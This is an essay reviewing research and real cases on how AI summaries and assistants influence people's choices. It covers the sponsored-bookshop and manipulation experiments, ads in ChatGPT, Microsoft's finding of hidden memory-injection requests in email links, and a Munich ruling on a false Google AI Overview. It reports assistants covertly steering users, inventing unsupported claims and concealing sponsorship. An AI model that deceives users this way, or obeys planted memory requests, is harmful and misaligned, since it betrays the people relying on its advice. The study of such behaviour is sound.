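People who rely on summaries often know what they are giving up. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a study in which all twenty people interviewed preferred using AI to going directly to news publishers, and thought the convenience was worth the trade-off for most of what they did. In Pew's 2026 survey, three in ten American adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5 per cent said they hurt it. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users think chatbots help their productivity.

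People also make mistakes when they read a source themselves instead of relying on a machine summary. *SciDaSynth* tested a system that uses a language model to help researchers extract data from scientific papers. People using the system were faster than those using the ordinary method and about as accurate, but both groups were less than 90 per cent accurate, even on simple questions. A reader who checks a summary against a long paper may therefore wrongly change a statement that was right.

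A model's answer can also include more points than any one reader would raise. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* compared four models with specialists who assessed papers on microbes and cancer. Different experts raised different points when asked what affected the strength of a paper's findings, and the models' answers tended to combine those points. The models still left out some key points, and two of the four sometimes invented or distorted information.

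People have a long record of ignoring good advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, when going halfway would have been more accurate. For example, suppose a traveller thinks a hotel is 10 minutes from the station and an adviser says 40. The traveller would settle on 20, when 25 would be a better guess. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the shoppers who sided with four reviews against a summary may have made a similar mistake, if the summary was faithful.

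People discounted advice in those studies but accepted it in the film experiments, possibly because people defend opinions they already hold, and few had a firm view on the colour of an animated turtle. That can't be the whole explanation, because the advice also replaced answers that people would have got right.

A system can improve the quality of its advice by declining to answer when it would probably be wrong, but *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that better advice helps only if users are still willing to take it. Seeing a system decline to answer might make users trust its other answers more, because it seems to answer only when it is likely to be right, or less, because it seems less capable.

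### When checking is worth its cost

Checking pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than the cost of the reader's time:

p × d × L > c

p is the chance that the summary is wrong or leaves out something that matters to her decision, d is the chance that the check would reveal this, L is what she would lose by acting on the summary, and c is the value of the time she would spend checking. She should check when L is greater than c / (p × d).

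Suppose a traveller values her time at $20 an hour. A summary says that a museum is open on Mondays, and checking the museum's website would take her three minutes, or $1 of her time. If such summaries are wrong 10 per cent of the time, about the rate in Oumi's test of Google's overviews, and the website is right 90 per cent of the time, she should check if a wasted trip would cost her more than about $11. That means checking before she takes a $40 taxi, but not if the museum is a short walk away.

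Omissions are different. Suppose the summary of a hotel's 500 reviews has a 20 per cent chance of leaving out a problem that would change the reader's mind, and each review takes half a minute to read.

| Check | Cost of time | Chance of finding the problem | Loss above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 500 reviews | $83 | 100% | about $420 |
| Read 12 at random, if 40 guests mention the problem | $2 | 64% | about $16 |
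| Read 12 at random, if 2 guests mention the problem | $2 | 4.7% | about $210 |

Reading every review is rarely worthwhile, but reading a small sample takes little time and is useful when many guests have the same complaint. It is little help to a traveller in a wheelchair if only two guests mention that the lift is often out of order, because the sample will probably miss them. The sample also has to be random, because the site may have chosen which reviews to put first.

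She doesn't know p, so she has to estimate it from summaries she has already checked. If she checks 30 and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95 per cent sure that the error rate is below 10 per cent, provided her checks would have caught any mistake. Her early checks are therefore worth more than the formula implies, because they also help her decide how much to check later. If she underestimates how much summaries influence her, as Wang and colleagues think people do, she may not see any need to start checking.

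The formula also treats p as fixed, which is reasonable for accidental errors but not for a strategic summariser. A site that learns that travellers check only expensive bookings can make its summaries of cheap hotels more misleading. Suppose 1,000 travellers each lose $10 because a summary left out the same problem. Together they lose $10,000, though none of them had enough at stake to justify reading even 12 reviews. Any one of them could have found the problem by reading all the reviews, which would have taken $83 worth of time.

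## Experiments with assistants instructed to steer the user

In most of the experiments on summaries, people read fixed texts and nobody was trying to sell them anything. But a company can give an assistant an aim, such as selling particular products, and let it decide what to tell each customer. Researchers have now given assistants aims of this kind and measured how often people choose what the assistant promotes.

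### A bookshop with sponsored books

The most direct test comes from two preregistered studies, in which the researchers recorded their predictions and methods in advance. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. A program randomly made a fifth of the books each person saw "sponsored", so sponsored books were on average as suitable as the others, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20 per cent of the time.

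Participants shopped in one of five ways:

- Search with placement: a search page showed ten results at a time, with two unlabelled sponsored books at the top.
- Chat with placement: an assistant showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. It used the catalogue's own descriptions and had instructions to ignore sponsorship.
- Chat with persuasion: the assistant wrote its own description of each book. It had instructions to push the sponsored one strongly and never to disclose this.
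- Labelled persuasion: the assistant had the same aim, but participants received a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- Subtle persuasion: the assistant had to steer people without arousing suspicion, for example by keeping its descriptions to similar lengths.

The first three groups took part in January 2026 and the other two in February. Each person in a chat group talked to one of five models, three from American companies (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and two from Chinese ones (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The results did not differ detectably between models.

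| Way of shopping | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Kept it after learning about the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

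Moving from a search page to a chat made a difference of only 4.4 points, which could be due to chance. Telling the assistant to persuade people added another 34 points, meaning that about 34 of every 100 customers chose a sponsored book when they would otherwise have chosen a different one.

The instructions for the two undisclosed forms of persuasion told the models, truthfully, that participants had consented to deception. This may have made the models more willing to cooperate, and a shop could not honestly say the same of its customers. The experiment therefore measures what a cooperative assistant can do, but not how readily assistants cooperate. Other evidence suggests that they often cooperate. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models without human participants. When given only a mild hint about sponsorship, the models recommended a sponsored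 flight about half the time, even though it cost roughly twice as much.

### How the assistants steered people

The assistants had to show all five books each search returned, so they could not hide a competitor. They steered people by describing the books differently. Salvi and colleagues had three language models identify the techniques used in the descriptions, and counted a technique only if all three found it. The table shows how much more often each technique appeared for one kind of book than for the other when the assistant was openly pushing, with no label and no need for subtlety.

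| Technique | Used more for | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | Sponsored books | 96 points |
| Links to the customer's own tastes | Sponsored books | 65 points |
| Plausible claims that the catalogue did not support | Sponsored books | 43 points |
| Popularity as a reason to read the book | Sponsored books | 33 points |
| Claims that the catalogue contradicted | Sponsored books | 3 points |
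| Caveats and warnings | Other books | 55 points |
| Flat, minimal descriptions | Other books | 42 points |

Criticizing the alternatives may have mattered more than praising the sponsored book. The researchers estimated that a customer was 21 points more likely to choose the sponsored book if the assistant attached warnings to all the other books and none to the sponsored one than if it attached warnings equally to both. The corresponding figures were 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for links to the customer's tastes.

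These are correlations, because the assistants chose their own techniques. A customer who was easy to persuade may have said things that prompted more persuasion. Superlatives showed no clear association with success, but nearly every sponsored book had them, so there was little to compare.

In the subtle version, the assistants mostly stopped giving competitors flat descriptions, and the difference fell from 42 points to 8. They still wrote an average of 29 more words about sponsored books than about others, although they were told to keep the lengths similar.

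### Whether people wanted the books they chose

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Those an assistant had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants created genuine conviction.

The same figures also suggest that most participants did not care much about their books. In every group, more than 60 per cent preferred a dollar to a book, although the average catalogue price was $7.40. People who hardly mind which book they get are easy to steer, but they also lose little, since the sponsored books matched participants' requests about as well as the others did. In every group, participants' confidence that the book was a good fit averaged about 3.8 out of 5.

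The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. In the group with unlabelled, forceful persuasion, 26 people gave up their book for the dollar and five switched from the dollar to the book. In the search group, the numbers were ten and five. Most people stood by their choice, but the first group's net change was about one in seven of the books people had kept, which would give a shop a reason to hide sponsorship from its customers.

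### Advice that leaves people worse off

Steering does more harm when the promoted option is bad. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal problems. In one purchase, the customer needed a fitness tracker, and one option met her needs and budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap product with few or no reviews, a product she could not afford, and one with subscription fees that would eventually exceed her budget.

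Participants rated the options, talked to one of three GPT-4o assistants for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first assistant was neutral and tried to help them. The second secretly tried to steer them towards a bad option. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| Outcome | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
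| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: ended up preferring the best option | 48.4% | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| Personal problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The second row adds the people who switched to the best option to those who already preferred it. The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 per cent for the first two figures in the top row, which do not match its detailed results.)

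The list of tactics did not make the assistant more effective, so giving it the aim was enough. But the tactics may have made its attempts to influence people easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 29 per cent of people who talked to the assistant with tactics mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them, compared with 13 per cent for the assistant given only the aim. With groups of 38 people, that difference could be due to chance.

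The groups were small, and the main tests treat each person's three decisions as independent. The effect is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Participants also had nothing to lose by picking a bad product, since they weren't really buying anything. The bookshop did offer a real choice, but none of its products were bad. Researchers could combine bad products with real stakes by letting bad choices reduce a small bonus, much as Marcoccia and colleagues charged people ten cents for each wrong answer about films.

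### Slanted rankings and political chatbots

Research on hidden steering began with search engines. Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested whether putting pages that favour one candidate at the top of the results would influence undecided voters. In five experiments with 4,556 people, they found that it could shift voting preferences by 20 per cent or more. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the test as part of a series with 3,600 people in 39 countries and found a shift of 39.0 per cent, close to the 37.1 per cent in an earlier experiment.

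These percentages are easy to misread. Epstein (2024), in *Multiple Platforms Effect*, calculates the shift as:

Shift = (p′ − p) / p × 100

Here p is the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate before the manipulation, and p′ is the number afterwards. If 50 people in 100 support her at first, a 39 per cent shift raises that number to about 70. So about 20 people in 100 have changed their minds, which is still a large effect.

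*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reports similar effects on topics other than elections, in three experiments with 1,137 Americans. The finding has held up across topics and countries, but Epstein took part in all of these studies, so they do not confirm it independently.

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Those who talked to a liberal or conservative model tended to move towards its position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. Republicans who talked to the liberal model supported a conservative position less than Republicans who talked to the neutral one. The conservative model had no detectable effect on Republicans, probably because they already agreed with it. Only about 6 per cent of participants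 asked for the model's opinion, so most of those who moved had not asked for it.

### Who notices, and whether disclosure helps

In the bookshop, 22 per cent of people facing unlabelled, forceful persuasion reported any bias. Since the persuasion changed at least 34 choices in 100, the assistant must have steered at least 12 people in 100 who reported nothing. About one in nine search users also reported bias, but they identified the sponsored books little better than chance, so their answers probably reflect general suspicion. Among people who noticed bias in the forceful persuasion, about 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored.

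When the persuasion was subtle, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61 to 41 per cent, but people also detected bias less often, reporting it hardly more than with placement alone. A shop using this method would still sell far more sponsored books than it could by placing them first.

Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. After allowing for multiple comparisons, the results are compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Disclosure might help somewhat, but most of the steering effect remained. The comparison is also weaker than one within a single study, because the labelled group took part two or three weeks after the unlabelled one.

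Only 40 per cent of people in the labelled group reported bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels but did not take them into account when judging the assistant's advice. Some may also have thought that an openly sponsored recommendation did not count as "bias", the word used in the question.

A larger experiment on a different problem had a similar result. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on an assistant that tended to flatter and agree with its users. The 2,610 participants trusted the assistant slightly less if a label warned them about this tendency, but the assistant influenced them just as much. A label saying only that they were talking to an AI did not detectably change even their opinion of it.

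Warnings worked better against slanted search rankings. Mind Matters (2025), a website about natural and artificial intelligence, reports that an alert in the 2017 experiments cut the shift in voting preferences from 39.0 to 22.1 per cent, and a more detailed alert cut it to 13.8. Only alternating the results between the candidates eliminated the shift. Perhaps warnings help more with rankings because a reader can scroll down to pages that favour the other candidate. In the bookshop, shoppers had mainly the assistant's own descriptions to judge the alternatives by. No experiment here tested this explanation.

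Noticing a slant may not protect people either. In *The Ultimate Mind Control Machine*, Epstein (2024) claims that the few who noticed slanted rankings moved even further in the favoured direction. They may have paid closer attention to the results, so this doesn't show that noticing made them easier to persuade.

### Selecting facts and arguing for them

The theory of strategic representation concerns a system that chooses which true facts to show. An assistant in conversation can also praise, warn, flatter, answer objections and make things up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared conversation with slanted written information to find out how much conversation contributes.

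Researchers at Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third read six cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. In half of these conversations, the model also had instructions to manipulate people, for example by appealing to fear or guilt. In the other half, it had instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

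| Subject | Conversation compared with slanted cards |
|---|---|
| Investment | Both versions strengthened and reversed more opinions, and led more people to invest part of a bonus |
| Public policy | Both versions changed more opinions, and led more people to agree to sign a petition |
| Food supplements | The manipulative version reversed more opinions, but the other version strengthened fewer |

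Conversation often persuades people more than a fixed selection does, but not always. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cards about supplements may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group. The shoppers in Wang and colleagues' experiment likewise gave more weight to customer reviews than to a summary. Since nobody in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment received balanced information, it can't show how much the selection of facts alone influenced people.

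More manipulation did not reliably lead to more influence. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of responses from the model with manipulative instructions contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8 per cent for the other version, but the two changed opinions about equally often. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, although this is only a correlation.

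*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, where voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers separately varied whether the information favoured this method and whether the assistant flattered the user. The slant of the information strongly affected users' opinions, and flattery affected them less. This supports the theory's emphasis on which information a system shows. However, the paper has not been peer-reviewed, and flattery is only one of the things an assistant can add to the facts.

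Selecting facts also overlaps with arguing. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the amount of factual information in a model's answers was one of the main sources of its persuasiveness. An assistant can present more facts in a conversation than on a card, and can choose the ones that address a particular person's doubts. Nair and colleagues' model does not include this kind of conversation.

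The bookshop experiment only partly supports the theory. Its placement groups tested position alone, which had little effect. The flat descriptions of competing books come closest to omission, since they gave customers few reasons to choose those books. If the correlation were entirely causal, the flat descriptions would account for about 8 of the 34 points that persuasion added. Many of the assistants' other claims had no support in the catalogue, so the assistants were not following the theory's rule against invention.

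A direct test would compare each book's full catalogue entry with a version made up only of true sentences that a program chose from it. It could also test the theory's defence by having some customers decide in advance which facts they must see. The nearest evidence comes from Maier and colleagues, who found that asking for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent across ten open-source models. Those models were given only a mild hint to promote the sponsored flight, and a model ordered to resist such requests might behave differently.

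### One session, no second opinion and no reputation

Participants had little chance to get other advice. Salvi and colleagues asked them not to look up the books on the web, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let people in the policy experiment leave the browser window. Real customers can read reviews elsewhere or ask a second assistant, although many people don't check even when it is easy.

Each of the main experiments also lasted a single session. Repeated exposure could strengthen the effect, as Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) argue in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*. In the *Multiple Platforms Effect* experiment, people used three mock platforms in turn. Epstein reports, in a conference poster and not a peer-reviewed paper, shifts in voting preferences of 42.4 per cent after the first platform, 56.5 after the second and 66.7 after the third. The later platforms added less than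 the first. All three also favoured the same candidate, whereas rival shops would probably promote different books.

The assistants also had no reputation to lose, whereas a real shop has to keep its customers. But that need may do little to restrain subtle persuasion, which participants rarely noticed. People may also be more trusting in a university study than in a shop, where they expect a sales pitch, so the bookshop results could overstate the effect on a wary customer.

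The results may not transfer between countries either. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between Indian participants and those in Britain or the United States. The Indian participants were more willing to act on their views about health and policy, for example by donating or paying for a trial, even though the information strengthened their beliefs less often.

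## Cases from products in use

Researchers chose what the assistants would promote in the bookshop experiment, but in real products companies make that choice, and they seldom publish their instructions. The evidence therefore comes from regulators, courts, security teams and measurements of public web pages. In most of these cases, someone documented a slant or a false statement, but nobody measured how much users lost because of it.

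### Google's shopping results

A comparison shopping service lists what different shops charge for a product. Google runs one, as well as the search engine many people use to look for its competitors. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for using the search engine to favour its own service. Google had given its own comparison results a primary position on its general search pages in 13 European countries (SCL, *Google fined 2.4bn euros for preferring its own comparison shopping service*, 2024).

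Google could gain from the order of its search results without saying anything false about its competitors, because people who assumed the first result was the best were less likely to reach those competitors.

A lower court largely upheld the decision, and the EU's highest court dismissed Google's last appeal in September 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024). Mondaq's *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping* reports that the judges found Google's conduct discriminatory, but did not consider it unfair competition, as a general rule, for a company to put its own service first.

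Google was fined for harming competition, which doesn't establish how many shoppers paid too much. That depends on how many bought from a worse or more expensive shop because they saw Google's service first. The number could be large or small. In the bookshop experiment, moving sponsored books to the top of a search page hardly changed what people chose.

### Hotel rankings and commission

Booking sites earn commission from hotels, so the most profitable order for a list of hotels may differ from the most useful one. Suppose 5 per cent of travellers book hotel A if it comes first, and 4 per cent book hotel B if that comes first. Both charge $100 a night, but A pays the site 15 per cent and B pays 25. The site earns 75 cents per visitor by putting A first and a dollar by putting B first. A site that maximises commission will put B first, although more travellers want A.

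Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating booking sites in October 2017 and started enforcement action in June 2018. According to The Caterer's *Government watchdog launches enforcement action against hotel booking websites*, the CMA was concerned that sites ranked hotels by factors unrelated to what customers had asked for, such as commission. It also objected to pressure selling, doubtful discounts and hidden charges.

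In February 2019, Expedia, Booking.com, Agoda, Hotels.com, Ebookers and Trivago promised to change their practices. The CMA's *Online hotel booking* adds that 25 more companies had signed up to the same principles by September. The agreements were voluntary, and Skift points out that the CMA made no finding that the sites had broken the law, which only a court could decide. The case documents a regulator's concern and a change in practice, but not how many travellers had booked a worse hotel because of commission.

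The principles require a site to tell the traveller if payment affects the ranking, and she must learn this without doing anything herself. The CMA does not accept a notice that appears only when she moves the mouse over it or follows a link. The site may, for example, show the notice on a screen between her search and the results. The timing matters because the CMA wants to protect her decisions to stop looking or click through to the next page, as well as the final purchase, from being distorted by a hidden payment.

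A notice of this kind gives the traveller reason to distrust the order but doesn't show her the order she would have preferred. In the example, she would know that commission had affected the order, but not that A would otherwise have come before B.

### Advertising beside an assistant's answers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and low-cost plans. By August it had extended them to countries including Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. MediaNews' *Reklama w ChatGPT daje sklepom w USA o 64 proc. mniej przychodu* cites OpenAI's own figures of more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries for early November.

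OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past reactions to ads. Someone planning a dinner might see an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers, that it will label ads and keep them visually separate from answers, and that advertisers will not see users' conversations. During the test, it kept ads away from users it believed to be under 18 and from topics such as health and politics.

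Anyone can check the ad labels by looking at the screen. Portfolio's *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026) reports that researchers who study sponsored recommendations agree that the current ads are separate from the answer text. The promise that ads do not influence answers is harder to verify, because a biased answer can look like an unbiased one.

An experiment outside any commercial product suggests why separating advertisements from answers on the page is not enough. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) describes how Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave twelve models medical cases, with and without drug advertisements. When the models had to choose one of four named drugs, they picked the advertised drug 47.6 per cent of the time with the ad and 35.0 per cent without it. In free-form answers that recommended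 the advertised drug, the models disclosed the advertisement only about 30 per cent of the time.

The ads did not clearly make the models more likely to choose a drug that was a poor option for the patient, so the models mostly seem to have shifted between defensible treatments. Omar was surprised by how reasonable the answers often looked. For ChatGPT, the risk depends mainly on whether the model that writes the answer can also read the ad. If it can, a border around the ad does not stop the ad from influencing the answer.

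Outsiders could test OpenAI's promise. Free users can turn ads off in return for fewer messages a day, so researchers could repeatedly ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads, and count how often the answers recommend companies that advertise. This would miss any bias towards advertisers that affected everybody's answers. To detect that, they could compare how often ChatGPT recommended a company before and after the company started advertising. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) instead examines who sees the ads.

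### Shop listings that machines find easier to judge

Sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for independent shops, do not control how ChatGPT works, but they write the listings it reads. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, investigated whether listings have changed since chatbots arrived. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people. The definition depends on effects, not intentions, so it includes changes made by a seller who merely copies the wording of a more successful shop.

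They used more than six million listings, about one million from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and five million from after it. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, read listings and decided whether to select or pass over each one. Frey and Ethayarajh then trained one model to predict these decisions from the text and another to predict them without it. The usable information in a listing is the difference between the two predictions:

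PVI = log₂ g′(y | x) − log₂ g(y)

Here x is the text of the listing, y is GPT-5-mini's decision, and g′ and g are the probabilities that the first and second models gave to that decision. Because the researchers balanced the two decisions, the second model could only guess, and g is about one half. If the first model gives the decision a probability of 80 per cent, the listing contains about 0.68 bits of usable information, compared with 1 bit if it gives the decision a probability of 100 per cent.

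Listings from before ChatGPT contained 0.645 bits on average. Later ones contained 0.143 bits more, about 40 per cent of the largest possible increase of 0.355 bits. This means the typical probability that the first model assigned to the right decision rose from about 78 to 86 per cent.

People did not find the newer listings more informative. Participants read listings from both periods and estimated how well someone else could predict their choices from the text. By this measure, the newer listings contained 0.015 bits less information, a difference that could be due to chance. People's guesses about their own predictability are less precise than a trained model's estimates, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

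Frey and Ethayarajh tested other explanations. If sellers had simply started using chatbots to polish their prose, rewriting old listings with GPT-5-mini should have had a similar effect, but it added only 0.018 bits. Drug descriptions, which follow fixed templates, did not change over the same period. Art and books, where buyers may dislike signs of AI, showed no detectable increase, while the increase for electronics was above average.

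The timing is harder to explain. The measure jumped right after ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot could not look at live listings and presumably few people were shopping with it. It then declined until October 2024, when ChatGPT became able to browse live pages, and rose again. Sellers adapting to machines would explain the second rise much better than the first. Also, all the listings come from a snapshot taken in November 2025, so the older ones had survived for about three years and may be unusual. But the measure was flat in the periods before the release, which is some evidence against a steady effect of listing age.

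Even if sellers did adapt, buyers may not have suffered. A listing with more usable information makes the machine's decision to select or reject the product easier to predict. The words that made decisions more predictable included "junk" as well as "scarce", and a shopper is better off with an assistant that can recognise junk. The study did not measure what assistants' users bought or whether they liked it.

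Sellers may still benefit. Among newer listings, one additional bit of usable information was associated with 15.5 per cent more customer reviews, a rough indicator of sales, after controlling for the seller and the age of the listing. This is only a correlation, and the average increase in usable information was just a seventh of a bit or so.

### Requests hidden from the reader

Some outside companies try to influence the assistant directly. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts to influence assistants' memories, by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The links offered to summarise a page with the reader's own assistant, but they also contained a request, which the reader was unlikely to notice, for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

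Many assistants keep notes between conversations, so a successful request could influence advice on another subject weeks later, when the user has forgotten the page and has no reason to connect it with the advice. The companies were legitimate businesses, including some in health and finance.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded or whether any user made a worse decision. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, such as a parent whose assistant leaves out the unmoderated chat in a children's game. The requests' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported. It sells an assistant and security software, so it has an interest in describing the threat as serious and its protection as good. The number of attempts is still evidence that ordinary companies think an assistant's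 opinion is worth influencing.

### A false overview and the company responsible for it

A summary can also do damage when nobody gains from the mistake. In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. Google's search box had suggested adding the word. The publisher and an affiliated company sued, saying that Google had confused them with unrelated businesses.

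On 28 May, the regional court in Munich ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. German courts had previously treated search engines as intermediaries for other people's content, but the Munich judges decided that the overview was Google's own statement.

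They gave several reasons. The overview answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and advised readers what to do. It also contained claims that were not in any of the linked pages. No link connected the publisher with the other businesses, and the article that Google listed first as a source did not mention the publisher at all. Only Google controlled the system, and it could have compared the overview with the sources but had not done so, even after the publisher complained.

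Google argued that readers could see the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that people normally remain liable for a statement even if readers can disprove it. They compared readers of overviews to people who read only the headlines on a newspaper's front page, and added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Pew's browsing records support the judges' view of readers, since people clicked a link in the summary on only about one visit in a hundred.

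TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the ruling is a preliminary injunction, which a court must review in full proceedings unless Google accepts it as final. CNA's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* reports that Google announced an appeal on 12 June. Google described the errors as "specific and narrow" and said that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, the company did not explain how to distinguish these errors from the way overviews generally work.

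A court in Berlin took a different view on 1 June. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the court regarded overviews as summaries of other people's websites, found that users understand them that way, and refused to attribute them to Google. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and the Munich case concerned a company's reputation, so the decisions do not directly contradict each other. Grünecker suggests that the most important part of the Munich ruling may be the duty to compare an overview with its sources after a complaint, even if the mistake isn't obvious.

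That duty would mainly help people and companies that an overview names. The court was protecting the publisher, and did not have to decide whether any reader had been put off buying its books. If an overview of a hotel leaves out complaints about the nightclub next door, the hotel has no reason to object. Guests kept awake by the noise do have a reason, but they would first have to discover that the complaints were in the sources.

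### Why cases cannot give a rate

It is tempting to add up such cases and conclude that manipulation is common, or that it is rare because there are so few. Neither conclusion follows, because the number of reported cases depends on three quantities:

reported cases = N × r × d

To estimate from reports how often summaries mislead people, we need to know what share of the misleading ones somebody notices and reports. Suppose people read a million summaries and report 20 as misleading. If they report one in every 100 misleading summaries, the true rate is 0.2 per cent. If they report one in every 10,000, it is 20 per cent.

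Some kinds of distortion are also more likely than others to be reported. The Munich publisher had a reputation to defend and the money for a lawsuit. Microsoft was looking for particular wording in links, so it would have missed companies that used other words. Regulators tend to pursue large companies, such as a dominant search engine, and are unlikely to give the same attention to a small shop whose software leaves complaints out of its summaries.

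Omissions are especially hard to document, because you need both the summary and the source material as they were on the same day. A generated summary may exist only on one person's screen, and someone else who asks the same question may get different text. In the Munich case, the overviews from 20 and 26 January differed, and Google had replaced the disputed text by the time of the judgment. The publisher could prove what the overviews had said because someone had emailed copies at the time. But a traveller who has never heard of the nightclub has no reason to save a summary that omits it.

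The company's own records may not show why the summary left out complaints about noise either. The company may have kept the 500 reviews and the summary, but a language model does not record a reason for everything it omits. If software learnt from past bookings which summaries sell rooms, there may be no written instruction to omit the complaints. A commission agreement is much easier to investigate because the contract states who pays whom and how much.

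### Whether disappointed users leave

Companies have a reason to restrain themselves, because a customer who regrets a booking may not come back. Leaving out a fault pays the site only if

g > q × V

where g is what the site gains from the extra booking, q is the chance that it loses the customer as a result, and V is what her future bookings would have been worth to it.

Suppose the site gains $15 by hiding the noise, and a typical customer would bring in another $150 later. If 20 per cent of misled guests stop using the site, each omission costs it $30 on average, more than it gains. If only 5 per cent stop, the cost is $7.50, and the omission is profitable. The risk of losing customers therefore discourages omissions most strongly for faults that guests are sure to notice and for companies that depend on repeat business.

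The threat of losing customers restrains a booking site less if guests blame the hotel instead of the site. It also depends on customers having a better alternative. According to Skift, Expedia Group owned Expedia, Hotels.com and Trivago, while Booking Holdings owned Booking.com and Agoda. A traveller who left Hotels.com for Expedia would have stayed with the same company. In the Google Shopping case, Google dominated search, so users who distrusted its results had fewer alternatives.

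Operators also have a reputational reason to protect their users from outsiders. If a company secretly inserts a recommendation into an assistant's memory and the advice turns out badly, the user will probably blame the assistant. Microsoft has therefore been adding protections to its own assistant.

The introduction of ads in ChatGPT is a chance to see whether users react. In March 2026, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that people rarely dismissed the ads. Its announcement did not include the metrics. People who trust an assistant as much as before may be right to, or they may not have noticed a change.

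Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S* describes independent evidence from a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze. They counted the unpaid visits that 1,898 online shops received from ChatGPT's answers, using the European Union, where ads had not yet started, for comparison. In the first 13 weeks after ads started, these visits fell by an estimated 5.9 per cent, though the true change could be between a fall of 12.6 per cent and a rise of 1.2 per cent. When they allowed for ChatGPT's faster growth in North America, the estimated fall was between 7.2 and 8.4 per cent. Overall, they put the fall at roughly 6 to 8 per cent.

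This might mean that some users drifted away, or that people used ChatGPT as often as before but clicked on fewer links or clicked on an ad instead. It is also hard to tell whether the countries were already diverging before the ads. Four of the five groups of countries failed a check for earlier differences, and a combined version of the check flagged a difference in 49 of 100 simulated launches without any ads. Even if the fall is real, a fall of this size is a mild reaction.

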